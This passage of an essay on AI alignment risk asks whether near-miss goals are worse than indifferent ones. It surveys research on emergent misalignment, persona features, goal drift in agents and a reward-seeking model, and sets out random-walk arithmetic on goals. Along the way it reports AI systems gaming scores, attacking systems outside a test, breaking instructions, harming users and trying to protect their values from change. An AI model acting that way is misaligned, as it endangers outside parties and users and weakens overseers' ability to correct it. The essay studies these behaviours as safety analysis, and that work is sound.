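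Readers of Woodruff's note questioned whether this model had become evil or had just learned to give unpopular answers, since harmful advice is unpopular too. One proposed testing it on unpopular but harmless views, such as doubts about the advice to follow your passion. Another suspected the model was imitating a person who says outrageous things to get a reaction. If so, training a model on people who admit to the same tastes with some embarrassment might not make it misaligned.

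A model can also take on characters other than the stock villain. In an interview by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code study, describes adding 90 harmless facts about a person, such as his favourite composer, to a model's training data. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment in which a model learned to use 19th-century names for birds and began to express 19th-century opinions on other subjects, including the place of women.

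These results may explain why a small change can produce hostility even if hostile goals are a tiny fraction of possible goals. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to act like some of the characters in its training text, rather than giving it a goal picked at random. Human writing contains many villains, but probably far fewer characters who are as indifferent to people as the paperclip maker.

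### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. They first trained copies of the model on bad answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and found that this had the same effect as training on insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

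Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in OpenAI's o3-mini. The training included no examples of bad answers and only gave the model's own answers a higher score when they were wrong. A score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues think broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The written reasoning of some models described adopting another persona, such as a "bad boy" one.

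Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find such a representation. At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks this list down into features, each of which is a direction in the space of possible states and tends to be active in a certain kind of text. They looked for features that were more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They picked 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million features, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers.

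The strongest of the ten is one they call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others have to do with sarcasm. To test what a feature does, the researchers changed the model's state as it wrote:

**h′ = h + αv**

Here h is the state at one layer of the model, v is the feature's direction and α sets how much of v is added to h. With the toxic persona's v and a positive α, ordinary GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. With a negative α, models that fine-tuning had made misaligned gave fewer misaligned answers. If we measure closeness by the size of the change needed, hostile behaviour lies very close to good behaviour in GPT-4o, because adding one vector at one layer is enough to produce it.

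It also takes little training to make a misaligned model behave well again. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to their original level. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues say that their result covers only this type of misalignment.

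The effect also depends on how much of the training data is bad. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code or 25% of the health advice was bad. They warn that smaller shares might be enough, because earlier studies changed models' behaviour by corrupting much less of the training data. In the researchers' own mixtures, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, while models still scored zero on the misalignment tests. Monitoring the feature might therefore give developers an early warning.

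Researchers disagree about whether personas are the right explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a fine-tuned model gives more evil answers to questions that resemble its training data. The paper measured each question's distance from the training data using the model's representations before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between this distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers found no general direction for misalignment that transfers from one fine-tuned model to another, and they say the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

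*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It identifies a small set of persona directions that exist before fine-tuning. Keeping the core of this set out of the model's internal states during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to an unmodified model produced misalignment. These interventions are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. Wang and colleagues also found the toxic persona active in every misaligned model they examined, but those models were all fine-tuned from GPT-4o, so a direction that transfers among them might not transfer more widely.

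The two accounts may both be partly right. A model could have a villainous persona and use it mainly on questions that resemble its fine-tuning data, which would also explain why Python formatting raises the rate of misaligned answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the effect was broad but uneven, and they could partly predict a model's answers to particular questions from its internal states before fine-tuning. They also tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

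### Whether good behaviour has been reversed

Emergent misalignment doesn't look like a sign flip, which would make a model behave worst where the original behaved best. The insecure-code models still refuse most openly harmful requests, which reversed values wouldn't explain. Strengthening the toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more crimes but doesn't make it state more falsehoods, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features does increase falsehoods.

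The kinds of bad behaviour a model shows also depend on its training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and finds that models with nearly the same overall rate can show very different kinds. These differences suggest that fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse a model's values, since we would then expect the same pattern every time.

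*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports further evidence from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the model's activations towards honesty, along a direction they had found in the original model. On a test of honesty, the original model had scored 56.3% and the misaligned model 46.2%. Steering raised the misaligned model's score to 74.6% or 79.4%, depending on the method, so the direction still corresponded to honesty after the fine-tuning. But steering only reduced the rate of misaligned answers to between 20% and 25%, so dishonesty was at most part of what had gone wrong.

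Cleo Nardo proposed the "Waluigi effect" in 2023, before these experiments, and named it after Luigi's wicked counterpart in Nintendo's video games. According to *Thoughts on the Waluigi effect*, Nardo claims that after you train a language model to have a desirable property P, it is easier to get the model to show the exact opposite of P. A model that has learned to be helpful has to represent helpfulness, and a user might then need only a short prompt to make it unhelpful.

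*What is the Waluigi Effect?* connects this conjecture to the older worry about AIs with a reversed utility function. It says that the effect, if real and robust, would be evidence for a danger that might otherwise seem remote. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a mathematical mechanism in which a model's overall behaviour combines several personas, and constraining that overall behaviour changes the personas. *Thoughts on the Waluigi effect* gives a reason to doubt that the claim holds generally. If a simple property and its opposite are both already common in the training text, further training on the property shouldn't make the opposite easier to bring out.

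The fine-tuning experiments give the conjecture only limited support. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona is strongly active when users try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a character, which is roughly what Nardo described. Nardo's claim also implies that a model with more training in good behaviour should turn bad more easily, but the experiments did not show this. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with "helpful-only" versions, which lack safety training and try to answer every request. When the models learned from written examples of bad advice, safety training made little difference. When they learned from scores, the helpful-only models became more misaligned. In the insecure-code study, the base model was also more misaligned than the safety-trained version.

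Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how a model's training text affects its behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards) from scratch, and for some of them added documents about AIs that made up about 1% of the text. They then described situations to each model and had it choose between a good action and a bad one. A model trained without the added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for one trained on added documents about well-behaved AIs and 51% for one trained on added documents about badly behaved AIs.

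Training a model on documents about good AIs didn't make it prone to bad behaviour in these tests, even after the usual further training in helpfulness and safety. This contradicts the simplest reading of the Waluigi effect. After the further training, and with a prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one without additional documents. Even the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the one without additional documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

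However, their test provides little evidence about hostility. The bad choices, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would help an AI with almost any goal, so an indifferent AI would make them too. A low rate of bad choices also doesn't guarantee that a model would stay well behaved if someone later fine-tuned it on insecure code.

### Hostile answers without a hostile goal

The reported misalignment rates leave out most incoherent answers. Betley and colleagues removed these answers before counting the misaligned ones, and Wang and colleagues had the model answer again whenever it wrote nonsense. We therefore can't use the 20% figure to say that a small change leads to hostility more often than to gibberish.

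Some models stay coherent while they turn hostile. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and was coherent 99% of the time. In other cases, misalignment comes with incoherence. Wang and colleagues' own reinforcement-learning models became less coherent as training continued, so the team used versions from before coherence had fallen too far. Models trained on text written by people rather than by another AI became broadly misaligned only if they were also slightly incoherent or had already been slightly misaligned. The clearest cases of hostility so far therefore come from fairly artificial data.

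The tests also don't separate hostility from indifference. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promotes something illegal or unethical. A model that tells a user to rob a bank may want to hurt someone, or it may not care who gets hurt. An AI could even want to enslave humans just for their labour. Such an AI could have a w of zero in the formula from the first section.

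It also isn't clear that these models have a goal. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. *On emergent misalignment* describes the behaviour as stereotypical rather than strategic evil, because the model writes whatever would sound most evil at that moment. The sadists in the white-noise experiment were willing to spend extra time and energy to hurt someone, but a model's answers to a few questions can't show whether it would give up anything to do harm.

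Carrying out a hostile plan also requires consistency. Suppose a plan takes ten steps and a model has an independent 20% chance of being hostile at each one. The chance that it is hostile at all ten is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. The true chance would be higher because real steps wouldn't be independent. A model that has begun to play a villain is likely to continue in the same conversation. But a model that drifts in and out of the role is much worse at carrying out such a plan than one with a stable goal.

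There are reasons to treat the behaviour as more than talk. The insecure-code models also broke ethical norms markedly more often in a test of decisions in social situations, and they were more willing to deceive. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave only when the user's message contained a particular word, so a test without that word would not reveal the problem. And if a model can act in the world, it may make little difference to the people it harms whether it wants to hurt them or is only playing a character who does.

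It is uncertain whether any of this applies to much stronger AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* calls the study of personas a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, and lists ways this could turn out false. Much more powerful AIs might have personas unlike anything human, or training might push them so hard towards certain goals that a change of persona makes no difference. Reinforcement learning makes the second problem more pressing because it rewards a model for succeeding at tasks rather than for sounding like a particular character.

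### Harm done for the sake of a score

In August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an experiment on a much stronger model. They took a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models and gave it large amounts of reinforcement learning on 80 sets of tasks where it could get a high score by cheating. They think training could plausibly look like this if a company didn't try hard to prevent cheating.

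The resulting model cheated in training and did worse things in simulations. It attacked computer systems outside the test, including ones it had described as real, when this could help it score well. The version from before this training never attacked such systems. The resulting model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy whatever was grading it, but no particular wish to hurt anyone. When there was no clear grader and no high score to gain from misbehaving, it appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain rewards beyond the task at hand.

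A similar motive seems to have driven a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test they were taking was scored. If so, the harm came from indifference to the company, not hostility towards it. However, METR had to reconstruct the motive from records, and Redwood Research, whose staff took part in the investigation, says the agreed scope covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

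These cases are close to the formula's description of an indifferent goal, with the score as G and people as a means or an obstacle. The fit is imperfect because the model Qi and colleagues trained treated people well when nothing was grading it. It behaved as though w was close to zero during graded tasks and positive otherwise.

Astral Codex Ten compares this pattern with emergent misalignment. Insecure code made models misbehave on many subjects without any clear purpose, while the reward seeker misbehaved purposefully but only in graded tasks. One possible explanation is the same as for the insecure code in the security class. A model that cheats because that is how to pass the test has an innocent reason, so it need not conclude that it is a villain.

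The essay also describes a theory from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who distinguishes "reflexes" from goal-seeking. A reflex is something a model does without thinking, such as writing in a clickbait style, and it carries over from training to ordinary use. Goal-seeking depends on working out what an action will achieve, so a model that hacks a company to improve its score has no reason to do so when there is no score. If this is right, the hostile answers of the insecure-code models might be closer to reflexes, which could spread widely without being part of a plan.

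Astral Codex Ten finds this very slightly reassuring. It also mentions hopeful speculation by Yudkowsky and others that if a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good in general, and developers wouldn't have to teach it every value separately. The recovery after 120 examples fits this view. It also means that very little training can greatly change a model's behaviour in either direction.

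The reward seeker's good behaviour is conditional too. In an ordinary conversation, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to comply by telling it that its answers were being graded and making the grader visible. One of the researchers said it is very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything is wrong with this model.

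## Whether a drifting AI would pass through the near-miss region

An AI that is safe when released may not stay safe, because its goals could shift as it learns from experience, edits its own code or trains its successors. If near-miss goals lie close to human values, an AI that drifts away from those values might have to pass through near misses before it becomes indifferent. An AI that starts out indifferent might also drift into them by chance.

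Writing on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik roughly describes a near-miss AI's values as human values plus random noise. If the noise builds up a little at a time, we can calculate how likely an AI is to reach a near-miss goal and how long it would keep one.

### A shell around human values

Suppose an AI's goals can vary in d independent directions, so that every possible goal is a point in a space of d dimensions, with human values at the centre. Goals within a distance of 1 are aligned, meaning close enough for the future to go well. Goals at distances between 1 and 2 are near misses, and goals further out are indifferent. The near misses therefore form a shell around the aligned goals. The AI's goals drift in small random steps, each equally likely to go in any direction.

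As the steps get smaller and more frequent, this kind of walk approaches Brownian motion. Berglund (2021), in *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations*, derives formulas for the average time Brownian motion takes to leave a ball and for the probability that it ever reaches one. The shell and its radii are assumptions that don't come from Berglund or from any experiment, and the numbers below for AI goals are new calculations that depend on them.

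The model also treats the whole shell as one region. If Grace is right that small errors do little harm, an AI could cross much of the shell without doing any damage.

### An AI that starts out aligned

An AI that drifts in small steps from the centre to somewhere beyond the shell must cross the shell, just as someone who walks out of a city must cross its suburbs. Random drift with nothing to hold it back will eventually go that far, so the useful question is how long the crossing takes. The expected time to leave a ball of radius b from a starting distance a is

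**T = (b² − a²) / d**

This assumes that the drift in each direction has a variance of 1 per unit of time. The average squared distance from the centre then grows by d per unit of time, 1 for each direction, and it has to rise from a² to b².

An AI that starts at the centre takes an average time of 1/d to leave the aligned ball and 4/d to leave the shell. Three quarters of the expected time to leave the shell therefore comes after the AI first stops being aligned, although it may spend part of that time back in the ball.

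In the formula, an AI with more kinds of values drifts away faster only because each extra direction adds some movement. If every step has a fixed length L, the average squared distance grows by L² per step, whatever d is. With steps of 0.1, getting from the shell's inner edge to its outer edge takes about 3/0.01, or 300, steps, compared with ten if every step pointed straight outwards.

A near-miss goal does little harm if the AI has no power at the time, or if people can still correct its mistakes. The harm depends on whether the AI does something irreversible before it leaves the shell, such as taking over a government or sending out probes to settle other stars. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so at each step, the probability over 300 steps is about 3%. If the chance is 1 in 100 per step, the AI will probably act irreversibly before it leaves the shell.

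One irreversible step would be for the AI to lock its own goals permanently. If it did this inside the shell, its goals would stop drifting and the near miss would last as long as the AI did.

### An AI that starts somewhere else

Suppose developers aim for human values and miss, so the AI starts halfway through the shell, at a distance of 1.5. Random drift could take it inwards and repair the mistake, or outwards to indifference. Berglund's method also gives the probability that it reaches the aligned ball first, which is 42% in two dimensions, 33% in three, 3.5% in ten and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ in a hundred. In many dimensions, nearly all directions lead further away, so we can't expect random drift to correct a near miss.

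For an AI that starts outside the shell, the probability of ever entering a ball of radius r from a distance R is

**(r/R)^(d−2)**

when d is 3 or more. *Brownian Hitting to Spheres* (2023) gives the same formula. Here r is the outer radius of the shell. If the AI starts twice that far from the centre, the probability is 1/2 for d = 3, 1/256 for d = 10 and about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ for d = 100. The aligned ball is half as wide as the shell, so these are also the chances that an AI at the shell's outer edge ever gets back to aligned goals.

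In two dimensions, a drifting AI enters the near-miss region with probability 1, however far away it starts. But the average wait is infinite, so entry could take longer than the lifetime of the stars.

An indifferent AI with many independent values will therefore almost never drift into the near-miss region unless it starts very close to the edge. If it starts at 1.01 times the region's radius from the center, its chance of entering is 38% even in a hundred dimensions. The formula also assumes that goals can drift outwards forever. If goal space has an outer limit, random drift will eventually reach every part of it, although this could take an extremely long time.

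None of this applies when developers deliberately push an AI towards the centre by training it to care about people, and they may stop too soon. Tomasik points out that moving an AI away from paperclips and closer to human values makes a near miss more likely. In this model, an AI that starts outside the shell would usually enter it through an unfinished attempt at alignment.

### Why a sign flip is a jump

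Sign-flipped goals need a different measure, because what matters is the direction in which a goal points. A complete reversal is at 180° from human values. Suppose we count every goal at 120° or more as roughly reversed. A standard bound from high-dimensional geometry says that the share of all directions that far away is at most

**e^(−d/8)**

For d = 100, the bound is about 4 in a million, but the exact share is about 5 in 100 million.

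In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given one. With a hundred dimensions, about 70% of directions are between 84° and 96° from human values. The goal of only making paperclips, which is indifferent to human values, is at 90° by this measure. An AI whose values become random will therefore almost always end up close to indifference. If its values kept changing at random forever, they would sometimes point roughly opposite to human values, but for less than two seconds a year on average.

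Drift is much more likely to reverse part of a goal than all of it. In the earlier example, humans gave health a weight of 3, friendship 2 and freedom 1. If drift adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight, freedom's weight has a 16% chance of becoming negative and health's has a 0.1% chance. The chance that all three become negative is about 5 in a million. Drift can therefore easily produce a near miss, in this case an AI that opposes one of our minor values.

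A full sign flip, such as one caused by a misplaced minus sign, makes an AI's goals jump from 0° to 180° without passing through any of the goals between. The small share of directions that are reversed therefore doesn't show how likely such an error is. Yudkowsky thinks it would take bad luck for an error to lead to a fate worse than death.

### How many directions an AI's goals can vary in

Nearly all of these results depend on d, the effective dimension, which counts only the directions in which an AI's goals can vary in practice. The table shows how much d affects them.

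| Effective dimension d | Chance of ever entering the shell from twice its outer radius | Share of directions at least 120° from human values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 10 | 1/256 | 5.9% |
| 19 | 1/131,072 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.000005% |

Some of the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a model's values mostly change when it takes on a different persona. If so, the effective dimension d could be quite small, even though a language model contains billions of parameters.

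Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured something close to this in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its average internal state while it answered questions in each role. They looked for the directions along which these states differed most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions were enough to account for 70% of the variation.

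The main direction was similar in all three models. It ran from characters that resemble the usual helpful assistant, such as a consultant or reviewer, to fantastical ones, such as a bard or leviathan. Lu and colleagues call a closely related direction the Assistant Axis. In the one model they could compare with its base version, the directions were nearly identical across the two versions, so the model had probably learned them from human writing.

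If the figure is 4, a fifth of all directions are roughly reversed, and an AI well outside the shell has a one in four chance of drifting into it. If the figure is 19, that chance is negligible. So depending on where the figure falls in this range, random drift could be a serious danger or one we could nearly ignore for AIs that start far away.

The true number may be higher. The other 30% of the variation is spread over further directions, and the list of characters, which another AI helped to write, may leave out some ways a model can vary. Two characters can also speak very differently but want the same things, or speak alike but want different things, so persona space and goal space may have different numbers of dimensions.

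Slow drift in neglected directions matters too. If an AI's values move quickly in two directions and slowly in a third, the drift may look two-dimensional for a long time. But in the long run, because of the movement in the third direction, the values are no longer certain to return.

At the other extreme, suppose that only the weight w that the AI gives to human welfare could change. Drift could then take w from 1 through 0 to −1, and the AI would gradually become hostile. A result from Lu and colleagues counts against this simple picture. In one of their models, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gives more harmful answers after playing the demon. Distance along the Assistant Axis alone therefore can't be used to predict how badly a model will behave.

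### The direction in which language models drift

The model's other big assumption is that the steps are random. Lu and colleagues tested how a language model's persona changes over conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user talked through emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious. In one case, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gradually moved so far that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

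The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous response. So the persona seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, though each user message also depends on the conversation so far. The model's movement along the axis therefore doesn't look much like a random walk, where each position is the last one plus a small step.

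Agents that work on long tasks seem more affected by their own history. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profits, while emails and news stories argued for a conflicting one, such as cutting carbon emissions. On a scale from 0 to 1, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated a profit goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. The agents could therefore drift towards whichever goal the messages favoured. Telling them firmly to ignore everything else greatly reduced the drift.

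Some agents also had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to their main one, and most of them drifted more after a longer first phase. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of that phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with nonsense, drift rose as the nonsense accumulated. They think the agents were mainly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

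Newer models drift less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund simulation and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. But when they had other models take over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A model that doesn't drift on its own may still inherit another's drift, which would matter if AIs took over work from one another or learned from one another's records.

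The direction can also come from the model's own training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked through 12 tasks with instructions to favour one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini barely drifted when told to put security ahead of speed, but when told the reverse, it was breaking its instructions in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to drift towards security and privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, began to export users' records without anonymising them, against its instructions, when comments argued that personal details made the data more useful.

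Whoever wrote the instructions would see an agent that insists on security as disobedient. But in the shell model, the agent may be moving towards the centre, because it falls back on values that most people share. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by inventing a security concern.

Drift also has a consistent direction when models simulate people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people value profiles based on the World Values Survey and had them talk to one another. By a strict measure, 1.9% to 6.4% of them drifted from their values, depending on the model. Across models, the shift was mostly towards "survival" values, which put security ahead of self-expression. Small individual changes can distort a whole population if they all go the same way.

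These experiments involve goals or roles assigned by a prompt, and Arike and colleagues say they didn't study goals a model acquires in training. The closest evidence on lasting change comes from agents that improve themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent summarise lessons from its past work and use them in later tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after three rounds, even though its underlying model had not changed. They also followed two models that trained on tasks the models had set themselves, and safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also reports that agents which start out aligned move towards unaligned behaviour as they learn which strategies are rewarded.

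Small changes add up in these agents, as the shell model assumes, but in one direction, which in some cases leads to something like a near miss. Shao and colleagues gave models a record of past cases in which certain actions had earned good feedback. One customer-service agent began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. A medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked before. Both agents had learned a rough stand-in for helping people. None of these studies found an agent drifting towards a wish to hurt anyone, although few of their tests could have revealed such a wish.

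The probabilities in the table don't apply to directed drift. An AI under steady pressure moves in the direction of that pressure, even if very few goals lie that way. It could cross the shell in ten steps instead of 300, or stop inside it if the rewards are highest there.

### What might hold an AI's goals in place

An AI may also resist drift. It will probably get less of what it wants now if it later wants something else, so a capable AI has a reason to protect its goals. Arike and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models sometimes tried to keep their values from being changed, although no prompt had told them to. An AI that could protect its goals completely would keep the ones it started with, whether they were aligned or a near miss. Menon and colleagues note that agents that don't drift might also be better at pursuing deceptive aims and harder to correct.

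Partial protection is more complicated. Suppose something pulls the AI's goals back towards the centre in proportion to how far they have strayed, with strength k. In each direction, the noise and the pull then settle into a balance with a variance of 1/(2k). (Berglund sets the case k = 1 as an exercise.) The AI's typical distance from human values is

**√(d / 2k)**

With ten dimensions, a pull of 5 keeps the AI at a typical distance of 1, the edge of the aligned ball. A pull of 1.25 keeps it at 2, the outer edge of the shell. A pull between these values holds it among the near misses indefinitely. If near misses are worse than indifference, a weak safeguard could therefore be worse than none, because it would stop the AI from drifting past them.

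Lu and colleagues conclude that current training ties models to the assistant persona only loosely. To tie them more tightly, they corrected a model's internal state whenever it moved too far from that persona. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to play a dangerous character, without making the model less capable.

Human values also drift from one generation to the next, which Tomasik thinks is somewhat dangerous but probably less so than drift in AIs. Human brains are very similar, and basic instincts rule out the worst changes. It is hard to imagine most people coming to want as much suffering as physically possible. An AI that lacks a robust sense of what people mean would not have these constraints.

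People can share a psychology and still hold terrible values. Tomasik gives the example of belief in eternal torment for unbelievers, which could become more popular among powerful people. He also notices vengeful impulses in modern liberals, himself included. On balance, he finds it plausible that human values will keep improving for at least the next few decades, partly because education tends to weaken traditional religious beliefs.

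## The argument that near misses are the worst outcome, premise by premise

The full argument that near misses are worse than paperclip makers has four premises:

1. Some near-miss and sign-flipped goals cause far more suffering than indifferent goals do.
2. Trying to give an AI human values makes it more likely to end up with one of those goals.
3. This is likely enough for the extra suffering to matter.
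4. The extra suffering outweighs what people gain when alignment succeeds.

Someone who accepts only premises 1 to 3 has reason to fear this part of goal space. They would also need premise 4 to conclude that people shouldn't try to give an AI human values at all.

### Whether near misses cause more suffering

Premise 1 is easy to defend because the word "some" means that one example is enough. A sign-flipped AI with an accurate picture of human welfare is such an example, since it would produce the worst future it could. An ordinary near miss can also be worse than the paperclip maker if it creates enough minds whose lives are even slightly bad. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik adds that some near-miss AIs would create many creatures similar to those people already sympathise with.

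In *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more*, a 2021 online forum discussion, the user steve2152 made the stronger claim that an AI optimising for something random, such as paperclips, would almost certainly create no suffering minds, unless the AI itself could suffer. The reason given was that suffering minds are a very specific arrangement of matter. This leaves out the workers and simulations that an indifferent AI might use.

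Tomasik doubts premise 1 partly because a near-miss AI might at least prevent the worst agonies. Whether this changes the ranking depends on how we compare agony with milder suffering. In the earlier example, an indifferent AI ran 10¹⁶ suffering workers around a star, and a near-miss AI used the same star's full capacity to run 10²⁵ minds. If the workers are in agony and the near-miss AI's minds are mildly depressed, the indifferent AI's future is worse only if one worker's agony counts for more than mild depression in a billion minds.

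Some people would accept that. DiGiovanni describes moral views on which intense suffering has "lexical priority", meaning that preventing it always comes first. On such a view, a universe of mild depression is better than a universe with one torture chamber, and many near misses would be better than the paperclip maker. A sign flip would still be worse than the paperclip maker, because it would produce agony on the largest possible scale.

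Tomasik's other doubt is that many near-miss AIs might create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned AI would. An aligned AI might also cause a lot of suffering if the human values it follows are not entirely good. For example, many people value wild nature, and DiGiovanni warns that agents who value it might spread wildlife to other planets, where animals would starve and eat one another as they do on Earth.

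These doubts don't refute the claim that some near misses are terrible, but the rest of the argument depends on how bad near misses are on average. Suppose 99 near misses in 100 cause no suffering, and the other one causes 1% of all the suffering that is physically possible. The average is then 0.01%, or one ten-thousandth. If a typical indifferent AI causes a millionth of the possible suffering, the average near miss causes a hundred times as much, even though nearly all near misses cause none.

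### Whether aiming at human values makes a near miss more likely

DiGiovanni supports premise 2 by arguing that suffering isn't an important feature of the world for most possible goals, so most alignment failures wouldn't produce an AI that wants more of it. But training that almost succeeds makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions, and a small further error could then lead the AI to cause harm.

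Tomasik finds a similar case among people in mercy releases, a Buddhist tradition of freeing doomed animals. Some organisations now order birds in bulk to release. Hunters trap the birds, dealers keep them in appalling conditions, and hunters may catch them again after release. Without concern for animals, nobody would buy birds to set free. Tomasik grants that human concern for animals presumably prevents more suffering than it causes, but he thinks the balance could be different for a powerful AI.

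He compares the risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no tax revenue at a rate of 0%, might collect none at 100%, and collects the most somewhere between. The near-miss risk similarly rises to a peak and then falls as alignment research goes from nonexistent to perfect. If people did no alignment research and built something like a paperclip maker, the risk would be almost zero, because nobody would have pointed the AI towards human values. With perfect research, the risk would be zero because the AI would be fully aligned.

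A simple model shows how this works. Let x, from 0 to 1, be the progress of alignment research. Suppose an AI's goal has a probability x of being about human values at all, and if it is, a further probability x of getting them right. The probability of a near miss is then

**x(1 − x)**

| Research progress x | Indifferent | Near miss | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
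| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In this model, more research increases the near-miss risk until x reaches 0.5 and reduces it after that. If getting human values right is harder, with a probability of x³, the risk peaks later, when x is about 0.63.

Nobody knows which side of the peak we are on. Alignment research has no unit of measurement, so we can't say what fraction of the work people have done. We also don't know what goals a very powerful AI would get from today's training methods, so we can't tell how often a failure would be a near miss.

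In the forum discussion, steve2152 argued that we are already past the peak, and compared alignment to throwing a dart. The bullseye is worth a lot of points, some other parts of the board have large negative scores, and missing the board scores zero. Slightly better aim could do harm if the player would otherwise miss the board. But steve2152 argued that everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend, and that the obvious techniques are good enough to hit the board, so better aim only brings the dart closer to the bullseye. In the model, this means the goal is certain to be about human values, so the near-miss risk is 1 − x and always falls as research advances.

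Michael St Jules, who had started the discussion, wasn't convinced by either step. He thought goals lay on a continuum from random to perfect. If moving toward the perfect end can increase the risk of vast suffering when a goal is nearly random, he saw no reason why it couldn't also increase that risk when a goal is nearly perfect. A better-aligned AI might be more interested in creating sentient beings, and it might come into conflict with other agents.

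The comparison with darts also depends on how AIs get their goals. steve2152 says it suits the kind of AI that he works on and thinks most likely. If an AI developed its own goal during training and hid it, the goal could be as arbitrary as wanting everything in its field of view to be white. The reward seeker that Anthropic trained is a milder reason to doubt the comparison. It treated people as means to a score whenever something was grading it, so developers who want helpful AIs can apparently still produce one with goals far from the ones they intended.

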